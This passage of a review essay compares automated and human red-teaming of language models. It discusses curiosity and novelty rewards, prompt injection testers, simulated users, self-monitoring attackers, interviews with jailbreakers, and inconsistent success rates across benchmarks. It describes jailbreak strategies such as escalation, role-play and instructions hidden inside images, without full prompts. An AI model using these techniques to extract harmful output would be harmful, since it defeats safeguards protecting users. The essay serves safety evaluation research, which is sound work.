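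Here $R$ is the toxicity score of the reply. The second term keeps the attacker $\pi$ close to an ordinary language model $\pi_0$ so it doesn't produce gibberish. The third rewards randomness. The last two reward prompts that share few word sequences with earlier prompts and have different embeddings from them. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

The novelty terms compare each prompt with everything the attacker has already written, so they depend on memory, even though Hong and colleagues describe the method as curiosity. Randomness alone does not ensure novelty, because an attacker can choose at random among the same few prompts forever without producing a new one.

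In a test where GPT-2, a small model, continued film reviews, the curious attacker caused toxic replies about as often as an ordinary trained attacker but used much more varied prompts. Against two instruction-following models, it also succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration led it to effective prompts that were otherwise hard to find.

Extra randomness did not match the effect of the novelty rewards. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, increased variety by less than the novelty rewards did. Rewarding randomness alone slightly increased variety of meaning but not of wording. Keeping the attacker closer to the ordinary model also increased variety, but it lowered the success rate.

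The most striking result is less convincing. Meta's LLaMA2-7b-chat had given no toxic replies in an earlier official test, but the curious attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier marked as toxic. In one published example, asked about college football, the model insists that it isn't a real activity. In another, it tells the user that a child can do nothing for a parent. These replies are confused and a little condescending, but few people would call them toxic. A program that searches for new ways to earn a high toxicity score will also find replies that the classifier wrongly marks as toxic.

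Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, divided red-teaming into two steps. The first uses a method that produces varied attack ideas but seldom succeeds, and the second trains an attacker to make those ideas effective. They report more variety with little loss of success, but say that researchers still lack consistent measures of variety.

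The lack of a good measure also affects the rewards. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that rewarding distance between texts does not necessarily vary the style of attack or the type of harm. For example, late in two of the runs in Tava's follow-up experiment, at least 80% of attacks opened with the same four words. Yet a measure based on three-word sequences hardly changed from start to finish, so a reward that used it would have given almost no sign of the repetition.

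Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computing and deals with the problem more directly. In its best-known form, the designer sets up a grid with styles of attack along one side and types of harm along the other, and the program keeps the best prompt found for each cell. In the insult example, translation would keep its place despite its 30% success rate because it would compete only with other translations. The method needs no theory of curiosity and gives the tester an explicit list of what it has and hasn't tried. But the program can fill only the cells that its designer included.

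In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid a fixed list. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. Their program breaks successful attacks down into recurring components and gives extra reward to a success that the known components can't explain. The aim is to give little reward to reworded versions of old attacks.

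They also show why variety matters when developers train a model on the attacks a tester finds. The existing tester PISmith succeeded 69% of the time during training, compared with 33% for another, RL-Hammer. Developers usually then train the model to resist the attacks found. After this step, however, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. He and colleagues attribute this partly to PISmith's repetition of similar strategies. The two testers also differ in other ways, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

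### Memory

Some testers keep a library of earlier attempts and use it to plan new ones. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses a designer model, GPT-5, to write complete red-teaming programs. Several candidate programs compete in each generation, and the best joins an archive that the designer uses when writing the next ones. The system also passes on one list of failed prompts and one of successful prompts.

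Before trying a prompt, a program checks whether that prompt is on the failure list. This saves queries, because the researchers set the target to always give the same response to the same prompt, so an exact repeat could never succeed. But it is a very limited kind of memory. A person who remembered a failure would probably also avoid similar attempts, or try to work out what had gone wrong.

The system can use its list of successful prompts to search for novelty, scoring each successful prompt by its average distance from the most similar earlier successes. In this mode, the average distance between all the successful attacks rose steadily over the generations, though measuring distance between embeddings may again reward prompts that only reword earlier ones.

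The best programs succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests against Llama-2-7B and 98% against Llama-3-8B. AutoDAN-Turbo, an older tester that also accumulates strategies as it works, reached 36% and 62% in the same comparison. A library of strategies evidently doesn't guarantee a high success rate, and something else must explain the difference.

Yuan, Nöther and colleagues changed several parts of their system to see what mattered. Replacing GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 as the designer made the results worse. Removing the better of the two human-designed programs from the starting archive stopped the system from improving after its second generation. None of these tests removed the lists of earlier prompts. Once the success rate had levelled off, later programs needed fewer queries per success, which the researchers attribute to accumulated knowledge, though better program design could also explain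 it. The evidence is therefore clearer that a capable designer and a good starting point matter than that memory does.

### A simulated user

*Dynamic Evaluation with Cognitive Reasoning for Multi-turn Safety of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes CogSafe, a program that simulates a user who wants some kind of harmful information and has a situation that explains why. It draws on a diagram from cognitive behavioural therapy that connects a person's beliefs and situation with their thoughts, emotions and behaviour. After each reply, the program updates the simulated user's thoughts and emotions, which determine the tone of the next message. It then analyses why the model refused and either continues the conversation or revises the last prompt.

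CogSafe also has a library of strategies. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 4,805 strategies from 13,311 published prompts, and grouped them into 258. When they replaced this collection with one drawn from conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed, that model's safety scores fell noticeably. This is better evidence for the value of a library than *AGENTICRED* provides, because the researchers changed the strategies while keeping the scenarios the same. The result also shows how a library can steer testing toward particular harms, since the new collection concentrated on two areas of harm and the model scored below average in both.

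The main test covered eight models and 1,790 conversations of up to five turns. The safety score is the share of conversations that are still safe after each turn.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.4% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 92.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 83.9% | 75.3% | 64.5% | 58.0% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.7% | 51.6% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 25.8% |

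One unsafe reply makes every later turn count as unsafe, so the score can only stay level or fall. Zhang and colleagues interpret the decline as a vulnerability to longer conversations, but a tester who made five unrelated attempts would see a decline too.

The failure rate at each turn is more informative when it counts only conversations that were still safe before that turn. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this rate was 33% at the first turn, 23% at the second, 18% at the third, 16% at the fourth and 27% at the fifth, so the simulated user didn't become steadily more effective as it learned about the model. The reasoning may still have had some benefit, because the conversations that stayed safe were probably the harder ones. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to compare five turns of conversation with five fresh attempts.

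The program also revised its previous prompt 83.5% of the time and continued the conversation only 16.4% of the time, so it was mostly doing something close to automatic rewriting, a standard method. Zhang and colleagues report more than 7,000 combinations of emotions, but their main experiments don't compare CogSafe with versions without emotions or without staged reasoning. Varied emotions may produce varied prompts without finding more kinds of failure.

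### Self-monitoring

*Metis* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) provides a better test of whether the cognitive part contributes anything. An attacker model analyses why its last attempt failed before it writes another, and an evaluator model returns a score and written criticism. The researchers call this metacognition. Tree of Attacks with Pruning already scored its own attempts and dropped the weak ones, so the main addition in *Metis* is the written diagnosis.

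On HarmBench, Metis succeeded 89.2% of the time on average across ten target models, compared with 82.0% for X-Teaming, the strongest competing method. Much of that advantage comes from GPT-5-chat, where Metis scored 78% and X-Teaming 49%. On the other nine models, the average advantage was 4.8 percentage points. Metis averaged 85.8% on a second benchmark, AdvBench, though two older methods beat it by more than 20 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

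Metis also used fewer tokens than X-Teaming, on average 8.2 times fewer and up to 11.4 times fewer across the five models for which Zhou and colleagues measured token use. These figures cover only successful attacks. On GPT-5-chat, Metis used 1,570 tokens per success, but 22% of requests failed after all five permitted turns. If every turn used about the same number of tokens, including those failures would raise the figure to roughly 2,800 tokens per success. X-Teaming used 14,095 without counting its own failures, so Metis still seems to use far fewer tokens, though the exact saving is uncertain.

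The researchers then removed parts of the system and, separately, used a much smaller model as the attacker or the evaluator.

| Version | Llama-3-8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 88% | 86% | 93% |
| Without the attacker's self-monitoring | 82% | 66% | 74% |
| Without the evaluator's self-monitoring feedback | 86% | 46% | 72% |
| Without examples of known strategies | 78% | 60% | 76% |
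| With a smaller attacker model | 60% | 58% | 38% |
| With a smaller evaluator model | 52% | 42% | 30% |

Removing the attacker's self-monitoring lowered the average by 15 points, removing the examples of known strategies lowered it by almost 18, and removing the evaluator's feedback lowered it by 21. The larger drop without feedback suggests that criticism from another model helped more than the attacker's own diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues call the metacognitive loop the main driver of success and the examples a scaffold, but on these three models the examples mattered slightly more than the attacker's self-monitoring.

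Using the smaller model in either role lowered the average by more than removing any one component did. Using it as the evaluator had the largest effect, lowering the average to 41%, and Zhou and colleagues call the evaluator the main bottleneck. However, the evaluator also decides what counts as a success, so some of that drop may come from the grading. The smaller attacker averaged 52%, compared with 87% for the usual one, DeepSeek-R1. Even with self-monitoring, the smaller attacker did much worse than the stronger one without it, which averaged 74%. This agrees with the control by Hagendorff and colleagues, in which the one attacker without built-in reasoning almost never succeeded.

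Allowing more turns also helped. Zhou and colleagues varied the limit from one turn to 15. Success on GPT-4o approached 100% within ten turns, while on Claude 3.7 Sonnet it kept rising almost in proportion to the limit. They didn't give the version without self-monitoring any extra turns, which might have recovered some of the 15 points. The fairest comparison would give both versions the same number of tokens, because writing a diagnosis uses tokens that a simpler attacker could spend on further attempts.

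Another useful test would replace the diagnosis with other reasoning of equal length, such as a general plan that ignores the last reply. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from longer reasoning rather than metacognition.

### The testers' own biases

Automated testers can rely on a narrow set of techniques even when their designers want variety. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues used a model to design testers, hoping to avoid the human biases of manual design, but the model kept reusing familiar ideas. When the target was Llama-2-7B, attack templates and the mixing of earlier prompts appeared in all ten generations, and a technique for suppressing refusals appeared in eight. The researchers suggest that the model had learned these techniques from published work on red-teaming, so it apparently reproduced the preferences of the whole field instead of those of one research team.

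Psychologists have catalogued many such habits in people, and some researchers have begun to check whether models share them. In *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human Pen-Testers to an LLM*, Inoue and Fry (2026) compared human penetration testers, who break into computer systems to find weaknesses, with an AI agent doing the same task. They looked for 13 cognitive vulnerabilities, including the sunk cost fallacy (persisting because of what one has already spent), anchoring, and base-rate neglect (paying too little attention to how common something is). The agent appeared much more prone to base-rate neglect than the people did.

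The published summary gives no figures, and the task was network intrusion rather than testing chatbots. A red-teaming model with the same weakness might pursue a promising reply for many turns, even though such replies rarely lead to a failure. A novelty reward wouldn't necessarily correct this, since the model could word each new attempt differently.

Some of the differences Inoue and Fry found had little to do with reasoning. One defence displayed a harsh warning when an intruder took a particular action, to make a person wary of repeating it. The warning had no effect on the agent, which had read it in the page's source code as soon as the page loaded and worked much faster than a person.

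## Studies of people who red-team models

Programs that imitate curiosity or self-monitoring depend on their designers' guesses about how people search. Researchers can also ask experienced testers how they work, or record them working. Such studies reveal methods that designers might not have thought to program, but give little evidence of how often those methods succeed.

### Interviews with early red-teamers

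*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The interviewers first approached those who posted most about jailbreaks in online communities, then asked each of them to suggest others. The participants included researchers at large technology companies, a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The recordings came to almost 27 hours. After the first interview, the interviewers began asking participants to share their screens and attack a model while they talked.

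They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from what people tell them instead of starting with a hypothesis. They attached 265 different labels to more than 2,000 passages and identified 35 techniques, which they grouped into 12 strategies and five categories.

| Category | What the tester changes | Strategies | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The form of the request, such as its tone or whether it is in code | 3 | 15 |
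| Rhetoric | The argument or appeal, much as when persuading a person | 2 | 5 |
| Possible worlds | The rules of an imagined setting | 2 | 3 |
| Fictionalizing | The genre, story or role | 3 | 7 |
| Stratagems | The way of using the model, for example by asking again | 2 | 5 |

Only three of the 35 techniques in this list come under persuasion and manipulation, while claims of authority come under role-play. The exact numbers mean little, since they depend on how finely the researchers divided each category, and one technique appears under two strategies. But the list covers a much wider range than the seven principles that Meincke and colleagues tested, and much of it has no obvious counterpart in social psychology.

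One of the three persuasion techniques is escalation. A tester wanted a model to explain how to turn all the matter on Earth into paper clips, so he began by asking how to get more paper clips. The model suggested building a factory, and he then asked for larger and larger quantities. Inie and colleagues note that later researchers called this technique foot-in-the-door. The tester doesn't mention psychology in his published account, so he may have found the method by experiment. Testers were using it before Wang and colleagues explained it with self-perception theory.

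Interviewees described a lot of trial and error. One spoke of a "trance state" in which he could spend an hour or two trying variations. Another relied on snap judgements about which techniques would work. A third compared his techniques to powders and potions with unknown contents rather than to a toolbox, because people know what their tools do. Apart from the professionals, most estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Most also kept no organised record of their prompts or the replies, though many thought they should. An automated tester with a complete archive therefore has a record that most of these people lacked.

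Some of the testers' other habits closely resemble automated search. They sometimes regenerated the reply to the same prompt until an attack succeeded, which is a form of blind sampling. One tester planned his work like a spreadsheet, with attack methods on one axis and characteristics such as age or gender on the other, as in quality-diversity search. Another said that once a model had put werewolves in a story, he could not return it to the original subject except by backtracking to a point before the werewolves appeared.

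Interviews also record testers' reasons for their methods, some of which would make good hypotheses. One tester wrote to models in formal, correctly spelled English because he thought careless questions on the internet tend to get careless answers. Meincke and colleagues later made a similar argument about credentials and compliance. An experiment could test the tester's idea by changing only the spelling of prompts.

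### What the interviews leave open

The interviews can't show how common a technique was. Inie and colleagues avoided most counts because they reasoned that a method used by one person is still a way of doing the job. They use "most" for more than 14 people and "some" for four to six. Avoiding counts is reasonable in a study meant to discover what testers do, but it doesn't help a red team decide which techniques to try first.

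Agreement between the interviewees is also weaker evidence than it would be in a random sample. They belonged to a small community that shared prompts, so several of them could have learned the same technique from one post. One interviewee estimated that no more than a dozen people were really active on Twitter. The researchers stopped recruiting when new interviews added little to their categories, which suggests they had covered this community fairly well, but people outside it might have used other methods. The researchers approached 12 practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to take part.

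Another team might also have divided the same material differently. The researchers coded only five of the 28 interviews together, and the first author coded the last 13 alone. One of the three coders had been an interviewee.

The interviews provide even less evidence about causes. People who called their prompts spells were often admitting that they didn't know why the prompts worked. In an interview for *LLM red teamers* (Dolan, 2025), Inie said that testers can explain their strategies, and that these usually carry over to new models much better than particular wordings. That is plausible, and escalation has lasted as a strategy. But the interviews didn't compare how well strategies and wordings worked on later models, so they can't confirm it.

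### A game that keeps the failures

People who describe their methods from memory will probably leave out many failed attempts. *Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) describes an arcade game that records every prompt a player tries, including failed ones. The player uses a 1980s-style cabinet or opens the game online, then chooses one of six chatbots to defeat. For example, the player can try to make a children's storyteller swear or talk a car dealership's chatbot into giving away a car. The game also records the player's age, gender and experience with language models.

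The designers connect this with research on creative problem-solving, in which people first produce many possible solutions and then judge which to pursue. Psychologists often study the first part by asking people for unusual uses of a familiar object. Valentim and colleagues propose to measure how many ideas a player produces, how much they vary, and whether the player becomes fixated on one. A jailbreak also has a fairly clear definition of success, which most creative tasks lack.

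The program checks each reply against a list of acceptable solutions. This makes scoring quick and consistent, but it could miss a successful reply that is worded unexpectedly, or count one that quotes the forbidden phrase without endorsing it. The challenges use different models, so if players find the storyteller easier than the car dealer, the reason could be the task or the model. Players can press a help button to reveal a chatbot's hidden instructions, and analysts would need to separate attempts that used this help from the rest.

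The paper presents the design but no results from players. Records of play could eventually show how often people who choose to play use each strategy and how often it succeeds, though not why it works.

### Case reports from professional teams

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024. They report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. In one case, a model that accepted text and images usually refused harmful requests in the text, but often complied when the instructions were inside the image.

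The team begins by asking what harm a product could do where people will use it, then works back to possible attacks. These attacks may not rely on clever prompts. In one of the five published cases, the weakness was an outdated component in a video-processing service, which testers could not have found by trying to persuade the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also test for failures that ordinary users could encounter without trying. They asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary talking to a boss, without giving either person's gender. They generated 50 images for each such prompt and labelled the genders by hand. They argue that a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it. Most jailbreak benchmarks measure only the harmful outputs that deliberate attacks produce.

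The team now automates some of its work with its own software, PyRIT, which can rewrite prompts, run standard attacks and score the replies. It can also repeat a prompt many times, which lets the team estimate how often a failure occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people involved for their specialist knowledge, familiarity with other cultures and emotional judgement. For example, they have tested how chatbots reply to a user who has lost a loved one, and are working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for deciding which replies are risky.

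Much of this human work is judging replies, so it improves the judge $J$ more than the transformation $\tau$ that produces the prompt. Studies that compare people with machines only by the prompts they write would leave out this contribution.

Human expectations can also be wrong. Microsoft had post-trained its Phi-3.5 models only in English, yet in the team's tests their refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. All three languages are common online, so this is little reassurance about rarer ones.

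Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt that produces a harmful reply doesn't show how likely the failure is, why it happened, or what other prompts would cause it. The evidence for their broader lessons is similarly limited. They chose five cases to illustrate those lessons, and they give no success rates or numbers of attempts for their claim about basic techniques. That claim is credible as the experience of a team that has tested many products, but it doesn't replace a controlled comparison.

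Employers also affect which failures their testers find. One red-teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* said managers had ordered his team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. Few of the red-teamers used research on actual users, and most testing came shortly before release. Asked whom their work was meant to protect, they gave answers ranging from teenagers to the customers of a single shopping platform. Eleven of the 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they considered poorly suited to their work.

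### Human and machine prompts for image generators

*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written prompts with model-written ones on the same image generators. The human prompts came from Adversarial Nibbler, an international competition to find innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe images. For the entry "Friday Prayers", the generator showed only Muslims, although other faiths also hold services on Fridays.

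The researchers selected 1,000 of these prompts as seeds, with 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence. The contestants had also explained their methods, and the researchers sorted these explanations into seven strategies, including ambiguous wording, negation, and changes of place or social group. Their method, Seed2Harvest, then gives a language model one seed and one strategy. Four models each write five versions, making 20 versions for every combination. A program sorts the 20 into four clusters by meaning and keeps one from each, so that

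$$1{,}000 \text{ seeds} \times 7 \text{ strategies} \times 4 \text{ versions} = 28{,}000 \text{ prompts}.$$

The models refused to write some versions, leaving 27,650. Five image generators (DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion) each produced one picture per prompt, and three automatic classifiers checked the pictures. The researchers also tested models that received only a seed or only a strategy.

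| Source of the prompts | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by Stable Diffusion's filter | Flagged by Q16 | Different places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 |
| Models with a seed only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 |
| Models with a strategy only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 |
| Models with both (Seed2Harvest) | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 |

Averaged across the three classifiers, the success rate was 26% for the expanded set and 25% for the human prompts, which Quaye and colleagues describe as comparable. But compared with the human prompts, the expanded set's rate was a quarter lower on NudeNet, which detects nudity, and more than a third lower on Q16, which detects inappropriate content more generally. On Stable Diffusion's filter, it was more than twice as high.

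The rise on that filter is hard to interpret. The filter compares images only with 17 sexual concepts, yet it flagged 41% of the images from bias seeds and 40% of those from sexual seeds. Either the rewriting often drifted towards sexual content, or the filter reacted to something else in the images.

The comparison doesn't establish whether people or machines are better testers, because their resources were so different. For the human prompts, the classifiers checked images that contestants had already submitted as failures. Each machine prompt got only one picture from each generator, and the harmless pictures weren't discarded, which put the machine prompts at a disadvantage. But there were far more machine prompts, so even at the lower rate, NudeNet flagged about 43,000 of their pictures. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, compared with months for the competition, but it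 couldn't have started without the competition's prompts and explanations. A fair comparison would give people and programs the same number of attempts, or the same amount of money, and use the same judge for everything they produced.

Quaye and colleagues measured diversity by counting references to places, nationalities, and religious and political groups. They also calculated the Shannon entropy,

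$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of references that go to item $i$. Entropy rises when there are more items and when the references are spread more evenly. It went from 5.28 in the human set to 7.48 in the expanded one. Since $2^H$ is the number of equally common items that would give the same entropy, this is like going from 39 places to 179.

Much of that increase follows from the design. The expanded set is about 28 times larger, and one of its seven strategies is to change the place. The models that worked from strategies alone provide a fairer comparison, because they wrote only 1,050 prompts. They still named 130 places, more than twice as many as people did, though 150 of their prompts also came from the instruction to vary geography. However, naming a place in a prompt doesn't mean that the resulting picture reveals a new failure.

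This method of scoring can miss stereotypes like the one in the "Friday Prayers" failure. A peaceful picture of Muslims at prayer contains nothing unsafe, and the stereotype becomes visible only when many pictures show the same faith. Microsoft's team generated 50 images per prompt to look for such patterns. Seed2Harvest generated one image per prompt from each model and relied on classifiers that examine single images. It may have found many new stereotypes, but its success rates would barely reflect them.

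### Personas for automated testers

Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tried to add human variety in *PersonaTeaming* by using personas, short descriptions of imaginary people. They started with RainbowPlus, an existing program that rewrites prompts using combinations of risk category and attack style, and also told the rewriting model who is supposed to be asking. In the insult example, a yoga instructor might want a rude name for a pupil who always arrives late. The persona doesn't specify this situation, so the model has to infer a tone, motive and setting from the description.

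The researchers wrote two expert personas (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). They also built a generator that proposes a new persona for each prompt. GPT-4o rates how well the new and current personas fit the prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. The program keeps the new persona if it scores at least as high, so ties favor novelty. The rating does not account for whether a persona's earlier attacks succeeded.

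They tested each version on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, with up to 150 HarmBench requests. Their diversity score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when prompts share fewer words.

| Version | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus without personas | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
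| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Generated experts did best overall. They succeeded clearly more often than RainbowPlus alone, and their wording was slightly more varied. The fixed experts also succeeded more often, but their prompts were somewhat less varied, probably because they all came from the same character. The two fixed users succeeded slightly less often than RainbowPlus alone.

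Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's goals make attacks more successful, while details such as age, job and family make them more varied. The results fit this idea, but the expert and user personas differed in both their goals and their personal details. Giving the yoga instructor an explicit goal and changing nothing else would test it properly.

It is also unclear whether the most successful persona, the historical revisionist, worked because it described a person. It moved requests into earlier periods, but RainbowPlus already had an attack style based on historical scenarios, and words about history were typical of its successful prompts even without personas. The revisionist may just have made the program use one of its best styles more consistently. A useful control would be to tell RainbowPlus to set every request in the past without mentioning any person. GPT-4o wrote the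 attacks, judged the replies and was one of the six targets, so a second judge would make the results more convincing.

### Practitioners working with personas

Deng and colleagues then let 11 industry practitioners write their own personas. Each participant rewrote prompts by hand for about ten minutes, used RainbowPlus-style categories for another ten, and worked with personas for about 30 minutes. They could edit the generated prompts and ask the system for suggestions.

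All but one participant wrote a persona based on themselves, usually including their hobbies. When they invented someone else, they tended to emphasise skills and expertise. They were also more willing to pursue harmful subjects through an invented character, and one participant said that writing "I" felt too close. This distance might protect testers from some of the strain of the work, but it could also make their prompts less like what real users would ask.

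All the participants were surprised by prompts that the system generated from their own personas. Several used its suggestions loosely to escape a repetitive line of attack. This is some evidence that a model can widen a person's search for attacks even when its ideas are unrealistic.

Participants who made more edits to the generated prompts had more successful attacks ($r = 0.79$), while those who wrote more personas had fewer ($r = -0.68$). Deng and colleagues conclude that refining prompts is more productive than writing further personas. But each edit also gives the tester another chance to succeed, and writing personas takes time away from editing. With 11 participants, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.94. The paper also reports that one participant had no successful attacks, but elsewhere describes a successful jailbreak by the same person.

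The study can't show that people do better with personas than without them. Everyone used the methods in the same order, so they had already practised by the time they reached the personas. The persona session was also three times as long as either of the others. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the ordering problem and call for a controlled experiment.

### Knowledge or stereotype

A persona contains only what its author wrote and what the model associates with that description. One participant noticed the result, saying that most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group instead of members of it speaking. In the published examples, the stay-at-home mother introduces herself as one, which a real parent would seldom have reason to do when asking a chatbot for help. Words typical of the persona's successful prompts, such as "homemade" and "mom", also fit the stereotype.

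The "Friday Prayers" prompt depends on a different kind of knowledge. Someone recognised that a common phrase could refer to several faiths, and that a generator might show only one. Seed2Harvest keeps such discoveries and has models vary them, which seems more promising than asking a model to imagine the person who would make them. But Quaye and colleagues warn that if the human seeds are too similar, the models' versions may repeat their biases. The rewriting models may also reproduce stereotypes of places they have little information about.

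Deng and colleagues propose using personas to check whether a model is equally safe with different users, such as a rural retiree or a non-native English speaker. Even a stereotyped persona can still be useful for this, provided the request stays the same while the apparent speaker changes. Their own program changes both, so its results don't show whether a model failed because of who seemed to be asking or what they asked. Deng and colleagues also recommend reporting the personas that failed, so that readers don't take the results as a ranking of dangerous identities.

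Researchers could test whether personas add any knowledge by asking stay-at-home parents to write test prompts and having a model write the same number using a stay-at-home parent persona. They could then compare the failures each set exposed, including any that the parents recognised as harmful but an automatic judge missed. If the simulated parent found only what RainbowPlus finds without a persona, the persona would have changed the voice of the prompts without adding a parent's knowledge.

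## Why success rates from different studies disagree

PAP, Zeng and colleagues' persuasion method, succeeded on 7.5% of requests to GPT-4o when Yang and colleagues ran it as a baseline for CognitiveAttack, their bias-based attacker. It succeeded on 42.0% when Zhou and colleagues ran it as a baseline for Metis, their self-monitoring attacker. Both teams took their requests from HarmBench and counted only the judge's top score as a success.

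The success rate of PAIR, a standard method in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the request, differed much less between the two studies, at 30.0% in the first and 39.0% in the second. PAIR was four times as successful as persuasion in one study and slightly less successful in the other. This helps narrow down the causes, because anything that made one test easier overall should have raised the success rates of both methods.

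### Possible causes of the conflict

The two teams may have attacked different versions of the model, since both tables list it only as GPT-4o, a name that covers several releases. Yang and colleagues also tested two releases of DeepSeek-V3, dated three months apart. The success rate of handwritten jailbreak templates fell from 77.5% on the earlier release to 22.5% on the later one, and PAIR's fell from 52.0% to 29.2%. The rate for PAP, which uses persuasion, fell only from 66.3% to 62.8%, so a new release can evidently affect one method much more than another.

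Studies that use the same benchmark may also use different requests from it. HarmBench's test set has 400 requests, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges. For the 17 commercial and reasoning models in Yang and colleagues' table, every PAP rate is a multiple of 1.25 percentage points, allowing for rounding, as a set of 80 requests would produce. Most of CognitiveAttack's rates on those models are not, which suggests that PAP, the baseline, ran on a smaller set. With 80 requests, 7.5% is six successes, with an uncertainty range of about 3% to 15%. Chance therefore can't explain a gap this large, but a different mix of requests might explain part of it. When Zhou and colleagues switched from HarmBench to AdvBench, PAP's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 42.0% to 24.5%, while PAIR's rose from 39.0% to 61.0%.

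The number of attempts matters too. Yang and colleagues set a limit of three attempts per request, while Zhou and colleagues ran each baseline with its default settings. PAP has no single natural budget, since one trial in the original study could use up to 40 prompts. Suppose that 7.5% was the result of three prompts per request, each with the same independent chance of success. That chance would be about 2.6%, and 21 prompts would be enough to reach the other team's figure:

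$$1-(1-0.0257)^{21} \approx 0.42.$$

In practice some requests are much harder than others, so extra prompts help less than this. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a method called SABER that allows for the difference. It treats the chance of success as varying between requests according to a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Researchers estimate these from a small number of attempts, then predict the success rate for $N$ attempts as

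$$1-\frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,\,b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This would let readers compare studies with different budgets, provided each study published enough results from individual attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that repeating requests can produce a high success rate without any attack method. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its responses set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests, the best method reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts per request, while plain requests, tried once each, scored 31%. The two evaluations used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but most of the best method's apparent advantage may have come from its extra attempts.

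The two teams may also have run different versions of PAP. The original used a model specially trained to write the prompts, so a team that gave the same list of techniques to a model without that training would be testing a weaker attack. Zhou and colleagues say they used the official code for every baseline. Yang and colleagues describe PAP in one sentence, without saying which model wrote the prompts or how many it wrote. They trained their own attacker extensively, and researchers seldom put as much work into a baseline.

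The last possible explanation is that the studies used different judges. Yang and colleagues required a score of 5 out of 5 from one judge, and Zhou and colleagues required 10 out of 10 from another. Both thresholds are strict, but two judges can give their top scores for different things. The choice of threshold also has a large effect. CognitiveAttack's success rate on GPT-4o was 49.5%, but 92.0% of the responses contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. The figures for o3-mini were 29.3% and 94.0%.

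Different judges have given PAP different success rates before. In a test cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge that matched strings of words gave a version of PAP 0% on every model, while another judge gave it up to 43% on GPT models. That difference of up to 43 points is larger than the 34.5-point gap between 7.5% and 42.0%.

We can't tell from the published details which cause was responsible. The most likely seems to be a difference in how each team ran PAP, because a different model version, request set or judge would explain the disagreement only if it affected PAP much more than PAIR. The cause matters for interpreting CognitiveAttack's results, which beat PAP's by 42 percentage points on GPT-4o. If PAP had scored 42.0% in that study, the lead would have been 7.5 points.

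### Averages over different models

Even within one study, two averages may cover different models. The optimised-string method GCG needs access to a model's internals, so Yang and colleagues ran it on only eight open models out of the 30 they tested. They compared its average on those eight with CognitiveAttack's average on all 30. The table below shows this comparison and two others, recalculated using only the models tested with both methods.

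| Study | Methods compared | Published averages | Averages on shared models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | CognitiveAttack and GCG | 60.1% (30 models) and 52.4% (8) | 75.1% and 52.4% (8 models) |
| Yang and colleagues | GCG and PAP | 52.4% (8) and 31.6% (30) | 52.4% and 45.9% (8 models) |
| Zhou and colleagues | AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR | 36.4% (10) and 27.4% (6) | 26.0% and 27.4% (6 models) |

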